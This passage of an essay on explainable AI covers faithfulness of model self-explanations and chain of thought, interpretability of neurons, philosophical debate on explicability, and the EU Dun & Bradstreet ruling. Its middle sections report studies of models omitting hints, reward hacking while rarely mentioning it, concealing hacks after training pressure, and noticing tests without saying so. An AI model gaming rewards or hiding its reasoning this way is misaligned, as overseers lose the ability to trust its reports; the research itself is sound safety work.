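This is a post-hoc explanation, so Rudin's objection to simplified copies of a model applies to it. But unlike with LIME and SHAP, the researchers can alter a step in the middle of the calculation, not just the inputs, and see whether the answer changes as they predicted. This is a stricter test of whether the model actually performs that step.

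The tracing cannot rule out that Claude carried the 1 somewhere in the part that the researchers could not trace. But the only evidence that it did would be Claude's own statement, and Claude would probably have written the same thing whatever method it used. As Lindsey and colleagues explain, a model learns to explain by imitating the explanations in its training data, and people who explain addition talk about carrying. It learns to add through a different process, in which training adjusts its parameters until its answers are right, and neither process requires the explanation to match the method.

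### Intelligible but not faithful

Floridi and colleagues ask for an answer to "how does it work?" that both experts and non-experts can understand. Claude's reply meets that standard better than the traced account, which needs a table and several paragraphs. But Floridi and colleagues assume that the answer is also true. Nobody could get an answer at all from the pneumonia networks. Claude gives one immediately and in plain words, but the reader can't tell from those words that it is wrong.

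Claude's inaccurate explanation matters even though the sum was right, because people use explanations to predict what a system will do next. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so a person who believed Claude's explanation would expect it to add twenty-digit numbers just as reliably. The two routes the researchers found would not be enough for that, because a rough size and a last digit don't determine most of the digits in between.

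An unfaithful explanation could do much more harm to the applicant at the bank described earlier. If a language model turns her down because of her postcode but writes that she has missed too many payments, she might pay on time for two years, apply again and get the same refusal. The letter told her what to change, as a good counterfactual explanation should, but the change didn't help because missed payments hadn't decided the outcome.

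Doctors face a similar risk if they rely on a medical model's written reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues say that seeing the model's internal steps could increase trust in its output "(or decrease, if appropriate!)". They doubt that the written reasoning can substitute for this, because it often misrepresents the internal process.

### Does written reasoning show what drives the answer?

Claude explained the sum after it had answered. Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, in a passage called a chain of thought. There is more reason to believe this passage than an explanation given afterwards, because the model continues from what it has already written, so the steps can influence the answer. The passage may still leave out other things that influenced the answer.

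Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the answer in the hint, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so a faithful account would mention it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

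In another experiment, researchers trained models on tasks whose scoring had a loophole. The models learned to exploit the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

These numbers are low, but the test is hard because a hint gives the model an answer it can use without reasoning. The written steps should be more informative when a problem is too difficult to solve without them. The test also measures omission. A chain of thought that leaves out the professor may contain no false statement, but it will mislead anyone who reads it to learn why the model chose A.

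### Google's accidental penalty

Training can make the omissions worse, as Google found in a training run that Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google had unintentionally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to require. For instance, a model that has to write a working program might write one that only passes the tests.

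*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released as a product. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

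If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, those percentages imply roughly 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to about 80. An overseer who counted hacking words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by about a quarter.

In a comparable Google run, where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the hacking words stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run. It is weaker evidence about the hacking itself, which might have increased anyway. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

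Anthropic has more than once accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning they write out, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood Research argues that such incidents can hide misbehaviour from the people who check a model, or make deliberate misbehaviour look like a mistake. Later models could partly inherit the problem if developers begin their training with an earlier model's reasoning. Redwood Research adds that the damage to the claims in Anthropic's own risk report was limited because those claims did not rely much on written reasoning.

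The accidents suggest a problem for the principle of explicability. A regulator might reasonably object to a lending model whose reasoning mentions an applicant's ethnicity. If the developer responds by training the model until it stops mentioning ethnicity, the reasoning will look better, but the decisions may not change.

Written reasoning may also become less informative because models need it less. Anthropic's interpretability team says in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The blog post *anthropic has some alignment problems* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI is using recurrent depth, which generally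 means running data through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. This technique can make written reasoning less faithful, although the report says that nobody has yet observed this problem in Astra.

### What researchers could read inside a model by late 2026

Researchers traced the sum as part of an ambitious programme to take a network apart and explain how all its pieces work together. Two of the leading teams have since narrowed their goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it could solve directly, with measurable progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that models do not mention in their text and finding its cause.

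One of Anthropic's newer tools translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activations from that description alone. The training aims to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. This favours informative descriptions, because leaving out something important makes the activations harder to reconstruct.

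The researchers used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but had not written this. A chain of thought can leave out this kind of information. Like Claude's explanation of its sum, the tool's output is fluent text about what a model is doing, and the tool's training does not directly reward that text for being readable or faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main cases with independent methods.

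#### Cammarata's argument about neurons

While those teams were lowering their aims, other researchers became more hopeful about reading neurons directly. The field had largely given up on this because of superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neuron. If so, a researcher can learn very little from looking at one neuron. Lindsey and colleagues built their stand-in to get round this problem.

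Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence, some of which he had helped to produce. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it was detecting a V shape that the two have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

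He thinks other apparent mixtures come from the way a neuron develops during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these patterns were unrelated.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, have one main function. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and measures, so progress cannot explain the whole difference. Cammarata calls his argument a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage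 depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

His colleagues followed with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more systematic study of another Qwen model. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. A second model, given only the description, could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. A description such as "fires on Colorado" will separate Colorado from random text even if the neuron responds to western states in general. They also used the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is harder to do with a vague description. They accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

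Goodfire is not alone in this. Months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a model's computation with about as few neurons as learned features. They built a method for tracing calculations through the neurons. If such tracing works well, researchers will not need a substitute for the neurons and can avoid the errors it introduces.

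#### Anthropic's return to neurons

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, re-examined the case against using neurons to interpret language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Earlier work had mostly examined what makes a neuron fire. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output when it fires. In an open model from Meta, they found a neuron that fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards writing "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

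In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because it allows a neuron to do unrelated jobs on different occasions, as long as it does only one at a time. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread out, so making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The neurons involved generally stand for concepts related to the fact.

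A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), applied the neurons to safety work. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in models, and helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge without removing it.

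#### Doubts

*Media Monitor* also relays two early criticisms of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, a criticism that was fairer in October than after the November studies. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, it would still be tiny. Some at Anthropic also still hold the older view that neurons are mixtures of several features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) takes this view and argues that the connections between units could be misleading even if the units themselves were perfectly readable.

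A more specific worry is how many neurons someone would have to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they need still rises, about twentyfold in that family. This does not refute Cammarata, since each of those neurons might have a single clear job. But reading them all would take more work in the models that people most want to understand, much as the hospital model with 4,456 readable terms was too large for a doctor to take in.

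### What a non-specialist could be told

If Cammarata is right, the bank could give its refused applicant a better answer than the letter about missed payments. An engineer might tell her that certain neurons in the model respond to her district, that they were strongly active when it processed her application, and that the model approved the loan when the engineer switched them off. She could understand this without technical training, and unlike the letter, it rests on an experiment that an outside examiner could repeat.

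Shone and Dunlap's approach would also describe how those neurons affected the output. A description of what makes a neuron fire can leave out the important part, as it did with "John". Their work on unlearning suggests that if a company announced it had removed dangerous knowledge from a model, an auditor might be able to tell the public, in one sentence, that the knowledge was still there.

The engineer would find it much harder to assure the applicant that her district had played no part. The engineer could switch off every neuron with "district" in its description and still get a refusal, but if the model spreads such information over many neurons, as it does with facts, other neurons might have carried it. The engineer also could not read her the full explanation, because it might involve thousands of neurons for each word of the recommendation.

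She would also be relying on descriptions written by AI agents, since nobody could describe so many neurons by hand. The descriptions might sound no more convincing than the letter did. They are preferable because somebody has tested them against the model's behaviour, but she cannot run those tests herself, so she has to depend on whoever did.

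## The argument that explicable machine learning is redundant

Suppose the bank could give the applicant a complete and true account of why its model refused her, so that she did not have to depend on anyone's tests. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) argues that the bank would then not need machine learning at all, because it could do the job with ordinary rules. Rudin complains that explanations of black boxes are often wrong, whereas Robbins imagines that researchers spend millions and get them right.

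### The catch

Robbins takes the principle of explicability to be a way of keeping "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. As he uses it, people have this control if they can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the software's decision. A loan officer can't do that if he learns only that the application resembled earlier ones that went badly. He needs to know which considerations counted against the applicant. A record of correct decisions doesn't remove this need. If software labels a man as dangerous because of his race, Robbins says, his race does not justify the label, even if he happens to be dangerous.

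Applied to a refused loan, the argument has five steps:

1. A refusal can seriously harm the applicant, so someone at the bank must be able to check that it rested only on acceptable considerations.
2. For this check, the loan officer needs an explanation that names the considerations the software used.
3. The explanation helps him only if he already knows which considerations are acceptable.
4. If the bank knows which considerations are acceptable, its programmers can write them into ordinary rules.
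5. Anyone at the bank can read those rules, so the bank doesn't need machine learning.

Robbins calls this a catch-22, after Joseph Heller's novel. In the novel, airmen can stop flying bombing missions only if they are insane, but asking to stop shows that they are sane.

Robbins illustrates the catch with two explanations. In one, the software refuses an applicant because she is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. In the other, it accepts an applicant because of little debt relative to savings and a high income relative to rent. The officer can reject the first decision and keep the second only because he already knew that height and race should not count and that debt and rent should. Robbins thinks nobody can use an explanation to check a decision without such knowledge. If a program painted a modern picture and gave a reason for every brushstroke, nobody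 could use those reasons to overrule it, because there is no agreed list of what justifies a brushstroke.

Robbins accepts that explanations are useful when software finds considerations that nobody had thought of. A diagnostic program might report relying on a very specific eye colour. Doctors could not say at once whether this was a good reason, but they could test it and might learn something about the disease. After that, he says, they could write eye colour into ordinary rules and stop letting the program decide.

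### Recognising a bad reason without a list

The move from step 3 to step 4 is weak, as Robbins's own example shows. Probably no bank has written down that height is irrelevant to a loan, yet any loan officer would object to an explanation that cited height. The officer would be relying on the general idea that a loan should depend on whether the applicant can and will repay it. A programmer can't turn that idea into rules without first finding out which facts bear on repayment, and the bank may have adopted machine learning to find that out.

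Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, makes a similar point about skills. People can tell whether someone has identified a cat on the right basis, or whether a driver made a decision for good reasons, but they find it very hard to write rules for either task. Researchers turned to machine learning because of this difficulty. Buijsman therefore calls it "blatantly false" that anyone who can evaluate an explanation could write the rules instead.

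That seems right for images and driving. It is less convincing for loans, where most of the relevant facts have names, such as income and debt, and a bank could quickly list many of them. The cases are harder when the loan officer has no immediate opinion about the explanation. Suppose the officer learns that the software marked an applicant down for applying at three in the morning. This might be a sign of financial distress, or she might be a nurse who works nights. Robbins would treat it like the eye colour, as something to investigate and then either write into the rules or discard. But borrowers' habits change, so the bank would have to keep going back to a trained model to find new factors to investigate, even if machine learning no longer made the decisions.

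### A list of considerations does not fix their weights

Even a complete list of considerations would not be enough to write the rules. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of a law school that has agreed to admit students based only on their college grades and admission test scores. The school still doesn't know which combination of the two picks out the most talented students, and it could use machine learning to find out.

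The bank's small lending formula has the same gap. It took off two points for each missed payment, which left the applicant with 7 when she needed 10. If it had taken off one point for each of her four missed payments, she would have scored 11 and got the loan. Both versions use the same two considerations, income and missed payments, and both would pass the officer's check in step 3.

Robbins could reply that once training has found the weights, a programmer can copy them into an ordinary program. That is true for a formula this small, but the bank has still used machine learning to produce something its staff can read, which his argument was supposed to rule out. The additive model of pneumonia risk is a larger example. Robbins sets readable models aside and writes as if the choice were between an opaque model and rules that somebody thought up. His catch applies, at most, to an opaque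 model with an explanation added.

The objection about weights also means that the officer's check is harder than Robbins supposes. Asthma would be on any doctor's list of considerations for a pneumonia patient, and the 1990s models were dangerous because they treated it as lowering the patient's risk. An explanation that only named the considerations would not have revealed that error. So the officer needs to see the weights as well, and he has no list of correct weights to compare them with. Records of past loans can show him whether missed payments predict default as strongly as the model's weights imply, but not whether it is fair to hold a payment missed six years ago against someone.

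The argument therefore does not show that explicable machine learning is redundant. But if a bank has agreed on a short list of considerations, the argument gives it a good reason to try simple rules or a readable model before buying an opaque one and paying for explanations.

### Explaining decisions instead of systems

Robbins's positive proposal does not depend on the catch. He thinks the requirement for an explanation should apply to decisions rather than to the systems that make them. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. She owes an explanation for the hitting because it hurt someone, not because children in general must be explicable. In the same way, he argues, people should decide which decisions require an explanation and use opaque machine learning only for the rest.

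Robbins has several uses in mind for machine learning. A program that plays the board game Go can lose a game but can't hurt anyone. When software flags a card payment as possible fraud, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the payment, so the customer makes the final decision. Robbins also describes a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and detected an arrest 30 seconds sooner on average. He says this program cannot cause harm, because if it misses a cardiac arrest, the caller is no worse off than without it.

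The last claim is too strong. Robbins mentions in a note that operators might come to assume that there is no cardiac arrest unless the program reports one, and could then miss some they would have noticed on their own. He also concedes that it would be very difficult to show that a program carries no risk. His proposal therefore needs someone to judge how much risk is acceptable without an explanation, and that person may need to know something about how the program works.

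Still, a clear advantage of attaching the requirement to decisions is that if a refused loan needs explaining, a bank can't escape the duty by switching between loan officers and software. Robbins points out that guidelines already partly tie the requirement to decisions when they demand explanations only for those that significantly affect people. Once they specify which decisions those are, he says, the principle no longer has anything to do with AI.

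He is less convincing on faults that are spread across many decisions. The bank's model might turn away creditworthy borrowers from one district even though each refusal looks defensible on its own. To understand that pattern, an auditor would have to ask about the model as a whole.

Babic and colleagues reject the catch but accept the proposal, and take it further. They think people subject to automated decisions should have a right to a justification instead of an explanation. They distinguish the reason that moved someone to act from a reason that shows the act was right. In their example, a man who fears he has a blood-borne disease gives blood because he knows the service will test it. This explains what he did, but it doesn't justify putting other patients at risk when he could have asked his doctor for a test. Similarly, an appeal judge assesses the reasons in the trial judge's written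 opinion without trying to find out what the trial judge was thinking. If a patient asks why software has placed him low in the queue for a kidney, Babic and colleagues would have the hospital answer with moral reasons, such as how badly each patient needs the organ and how likely the transplant is to succeed.

It is doubtful that this carries out Robbins's proposal, although Babic and colleagues suggest that it does. A hospital could give the patient an excellent justification for his place in the queue even if the software had put him there because of his race. For Robbins, the consideration the software actually used matters even when the result is correct. Babic and colleagues also accept that a society may want to exclude race from such decisions, whatever the consequences. To enforce that, someone has to find out what the software used. Comparing the places given to black and white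 patients would reveal a large disparity, but it would not show whether race affected a particular patient's place.

### Robbins's later view

Six years later, in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) made a different argument, which covers only post-hoc explanations of single outputs and depends on whether anyone can check the output independently. If software says that a mole is cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is. Robbins argues that the biopsy gives the doctor control, so an explanation adds nothing of ethical value. This argument holds for the moles that the software flags. But if doctors leave the other moles alone, as they normally would, nobody checks for cancers that the software missed.

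Nobody can check in this way whether software has picked the best candidate for a job, and Robbins says the same of loan refusals. He agrees that the people using such software need to know its reasons, but he doesn't believe post-hoc methods can supply them. A lending model that never receives an applicant's race could still reconstruct it from her address, her name, or a combination of facts that no one would think to look for, so an explanation that doesn't mention race does very little to prove that race played no part. The patterns a model uses may also have no equivalent in human language, so he compares the explanation to a translation from a language that nobody can read. He concludes that these explanations can suggest hypotheses to scientists but have no ethical value.

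The comparison leaves out ways of checking the translation. Bin Tareaf and colleagues checked SHAP and LIME against a model they could read, and the researchers who traced Claude's arithmetic tested their account by changing steps inside the model. Robbins is right that an explanation cannot clear a model of using race, but it can give grounds for suspicion, for instance by showing that an address counted heavily. An officer who overrules a refusal for that reason has done something of ethical value. *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine* (Herzog, 2022) takes the opposite view to Robbins, arguing that explicable systems strengthen autonomy, beneficence and fairness, partly through direct contact between patients and physicians.

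Robbins's practical advice has moved closer to Rudin's. In 2019 he wanted hand-written rules for every decision that requires an explanation. In 2025 he recommended avoiding black boxes wherever interpretability is required, which allows the use of a trained model that people can read.

### A duty that other duties can outweigh

Robbins argues against treating explicability as a strict requirement. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, replies that it is better understood as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Medical ethicists usually treat their four principles this way. A doctor has a duty to keep a patient's confidence, for example, but may have to break it to save a life. On Cheon's account, the duty of explicability applies when software assesses people's abilities, character or other attributes in ways that affect their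 lives, as in sentencing or hiring. It does not apply to a program that plays Go, so Cheon and Robbins agree about low-risk uses.

Cheon names four things that could outweigh the duty: accuracy, speed, privacy and fairness. They are not equally persuasive.

Accuracy can take priority over explicability in medical diagnosis, where errors have severe consequences and the most accurate models may be the hardest to understand. But on tables of patient data, the readable models described earlier were usually almost as accurate as the opaque ones, so a hospital would have to show that it had to choose between accuracy and explicability.

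In an emergency or in financial trading, there may be no time to produce a detailed explanation, but this only justifies delaying it. An emergency service could keep a record and explain the decision the next day, although that would be too late for the operator who had to decide whether to follow the program's advice.

Explanations could also expose private information about job applicants. An employer that tells a woman why she ranked below another candidate might reveal something new about that person, though explaining how her own qualifications counted reveals nothing new about anyone else.

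Cheon's argument about fairness is the least convincing. A simple, readable model may rely on facts that are closely correlated with race or gender, and Cheon suggests that less explicability might then promote fairness. But an opaque model can rely on the same facts, and in a readable one people can at least see and remove them.

Cheon holds that any trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept or consent to it. On this view, experts could not decide alone that a more accurate black box was worth having.

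### Who is owed an explanation?

Robbins thinks an explanation should go to the software's user, who is responsible for the decision. If a refused loan applicant learns from the software that her debt was too high for her income, she will probably not know whether it was high enough to justify the refusal, but the loan officer will. Robbins accepts that she may sometimes be entitled to the explanation for another purpose, such as contesting an error, but says that giving it to her does not establish control over the decision.

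Cheon objects that control is only one of two purposes of explanation. Decision-makers need explanations to make an informed choice about when to follow the software, and decision-recipients need them so that their trust is warranted. Earlier writers had mostly argued for one group or the other, and Cheon thinks both sides were partly right.

Cheon distinguishes five roles, which one person may combine. Someone who follows a film recommendation, for example, is both decision-maker and decision-recipient. At the bank, the roles would look like this:

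| Role | At the bank | Duty to make the software explicable | Owed an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The engineers who build the model | The most direct, since only they can do it | No, though it helps them find errors |
| Managing user | The directors who choose to adopt it | To demand it from the developers | No |
| Decision-maker | The loan officer | To contribute, like everyone involved in using it | Yes, for an informed choice |
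| Decision-recipient | The applicant | None | Yes, for warranted trust |
| Regulator | The public authority that supervises lending | To make sure that others do it | Sometimes, on behalf of applicants and citizens |

The argument about trust builds on Jones's definition of trustworthiness. Software can't be responsive to the people who count on it, so Cheon applies the definition to the whole arrangement of software, people and institutions. Applicants expect that arrangement to treat them fairly. If nobody can tell what the decisions rest on, nobody can tell whether the arrangement treats applicants fairly, so their trust is not warranted. Cheon cares about whether trust is warranted rather than about raising the level of trust, which may be good for business but creates no moral duty to explain anything. Cheon's claim is much more modest than the one Floridi and colleagues made about public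 trust.

This shows that somebody must understand the decisions, but it is less clear that the applicant must. If she can't judge her debt-to-income ratio, an independent examiner could judge it for her, and she might have good reason to trust the examiner. Cheon answers only that an explanation can be necessary for her without being sufficient. A better answer is that she knows things that the officer and the examiner don't. Without any training in finance, she may see at once that the bank has counted a loan she repaid last year, and no one else may be able to notice the mistake.

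### A fifth principle, or a means to the other four?

Cheon treats explicability as a duty alongside the four principles of medical ethics, and also as a means to autonomy and trustworthiness. Some critics think it can't be both. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence in medicine*, calls their position reductionist, because they believe the four older principles already cover everything explicability requires.

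The critics' case builds on the supporting role that Floridi and colleagues gave to explicability. If a patient can't give informed consent to something nobody has explained to her, then respect for autonomy already requires explanations, and the critics argue in the same way from justice and the prevention of harm. Since explanations always matter because of something else, the critics see explicability as a condition for following the other principles and not as another principle. Unlike Cheon, they would say that a hospital facing a hard choice between an accurate black box and a weaker readable model is weighing the good that accuracy does against patients' autonomy, or against justice, and that explicability is not a separate consideration.

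Adams replies that the critics wrongly assume a principle must be among the most general norms in ethics. The four medical principles were originally meant to sit at a middle level, where people who disagree about moral theory can still agree on how to act. Adams argues that explicability fits there because, on any plausible moral theory, professionals must understand their tools if they are to be responsible for the results. There is also a precedent for a principle about other principles. The philosopher Joseph DeMarco proposed that doctors should try to prevent the four from coming into conflict, a principle that cannot be derived from the four because it is about them.

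The precedent is rather weak, since DeMarco's principle is itself only a proposal. It also isn't closely analogous to explicability. Each of the four principles can be satisfied without any effort to keep them from conflicting, whereas the critics argue that autonomy and justice often can't be satisfied without explanations. The critics seem to have the stronger case logically.

Adams also considers whether a principle of explicability might condemn much of ordinary medicine, since doctors often can't say how they reached a judgment. Exempting doctors would look like a double standard. Adams answers that people can often explain a doctor's decision through the training and professional norms behind it, even if the doctor can't, and that AI systems have no comparable background. Training and norms may explain why doctors in general treat a condition in a certain way, but they are less useful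 for explaining why one doctor sent a particular patient home, which is what the patient would want to know.

Calling explicability a principle makes little difference when a hospital or a bank has a particular decision to make. A requirement derived from justice can be just as binding, and Cheon, Robbins and the critics all agree that some harmless systems need no explanation. The label may have more effect on what researchers choose to work on. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) reviewed 425 sources to find tools that could help developers apply the five principles. They sorted the tools by principle and by stage of development, from the first business plan to monitoring after release. Explicability at the testing stage had the most tools, and most of these were statistical methods for post-hoc explanation, such as LIME and SHAP. Almost all the tools for beneficence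 were for the planning stages.

Morley and colleagues, including Floridi himself, call this an "overreliance on 'explicability'". They suggest two causes. Explaining an algorithm's output looks like a mathematical problem, which attracts people who want a technical fix. Developers may also expect an explicable system to be fair and accountable, because explicability is connected with all four of the other principles, for which Morley and colleagues call it a "second order principle". Their review ended in July 2019, and the available tools have changed since, but the assumption is still tempting. A bank that runs SHAP on its lending model just before release may believe it has dealt with fairness without having asked whether the model should count missed payments so heavily, or whether it should be deciding loans at all.

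## A refused phone contract in Vienna: what the law counts as an explanation

Robbins and Cheon disagree about whether anyone owes a refused applicant an explanation. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her a right to information if software alone made the decision, but lawyers disputed for years how much that right covered. The leading case is now *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which began with a phone contract worth €10 a month and which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025.

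### The refusal and the company's answer

A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specialises in such assessments, had carried it out. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Article 15 of the GDPR requires.

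The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell CK more because of a trade secret. It had sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that CK could not tell from this how the company had arrived at its forecast of her behaviour. That decision became final, but the company told her nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city replied that the company had already done enough.

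CK then took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to disclose the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

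There was good reason to want the company's answer checked, because the score it had disclosed gave CK a very good credit rating, yet in the assessment behind the refusal she was judged not creditworthy enough to pay €10 a month. Like Claude's account of its addition, the answer was easy to follow but apparently did not describe what had happened. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR entitled CK to know.

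### What the Court requires

The Court answered on 27 February 2025. It first compared translations of the GDPR. Where the English text has "meaningful", the Dutch has a word closer to "useful", the Romanian one closer to "relevant" and the Polish one closer to "important". The Court treated these senses as complementary. For "logic", the Czech text uses a word for "procedure" and the Polish text a word for "principles", and the Court used both. It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result.

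A company cannot meet this requirement merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The expert's formula could therefore only supplement a clearer answer. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The complexity of the calculations does not excuse the company from this duty. Here the Court was stricter than the EU's expert group, which had accepted record-keeping and audits as substitutes when nobody could explain a "black box".

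The ruling requires an explanation that the customer can understand, and the words "actually applied" mean that it must also be faithful. A company that used LIME to explain an opaque model might give a customer an understandable explanation and still fail this requirement if the explanation named the wrong factors. The judgment does not discuss such methods, so lower courts will have to decide how much inaccuracy to accept.

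The Court reasoned that unless people know the reasons for an automated decision, they cannot properly use their GDPR rights to give their view of it and contest it. The Court did not appeal to trust, and its justification would hold even if explanations made people more suspicious of credit scores.

The ruling also settled a long dispute over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) had argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that it contains no binding right, since the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, one of the non-binding paragraphs that introduce the law. The Court read the recital together with Article 15 and found "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result.

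The right applies only to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet only calculated a score, and the operator refused the contract. A score can itself count as an automated decision, however, under the Court's 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that it does if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Without that rule, the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the operator could say it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

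### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which the expert's list of scores might have contained.

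CK can therefore receive an account she understands, while a judge uses the formula to check that the account is true. This division is sensible because CK probably could not have checked the formula herself, but any warranted trust she has in the explanation will depend on the judge. The authority or court needs the skill to do the checking and must do it reasonably quickly. CK waited more than five years after her first victory for this ruling, and the national court still had to decide the dispute, as the Court of Justice of the European Union notes in its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

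### Counterfactual explanations

The Court said, as an example, that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment does not use the term.

Wachter and colleagues proposed such explanations for automated decisions in 2017. Their definition also requires all other inputs to stay the same, and the best explanation changes the inputs as little as possible. They borrow this idea from philosophers such as David Lewis, who analyse "if" statements by asking what would be true in the closest possible world.

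A company can find a counterfactual by changing the inputs and seeing how the model's output changes, so it does not have to reveal the model or even understand it. Wachter and colleagues think the counterfactual can help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

An invented phone company will show how well this works. It scores customers as follows and accepts anyone who reaches 35:

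score = 20 + 10 × monthly income (in thousands of euros) − 8 × missed payments − 5 × recent moves

An applicant earns €2,500 a month, has missed two payments and has moved once.

| Change | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 + 25 − 16 − 5 | 24 | Refused |
| No missed payments | 20 + 25 − 0 − 5 | 40 | Accepted |
| Income of €3,600 | 20 + 36 − 16 − 5 | 35 | Accepted |
| One missed payment instead of two | 20 + 25 − 8 − 5 | 32 | Refused |
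| No recent move | 20 + 25 − 16 − 0 | 29 | Refused |

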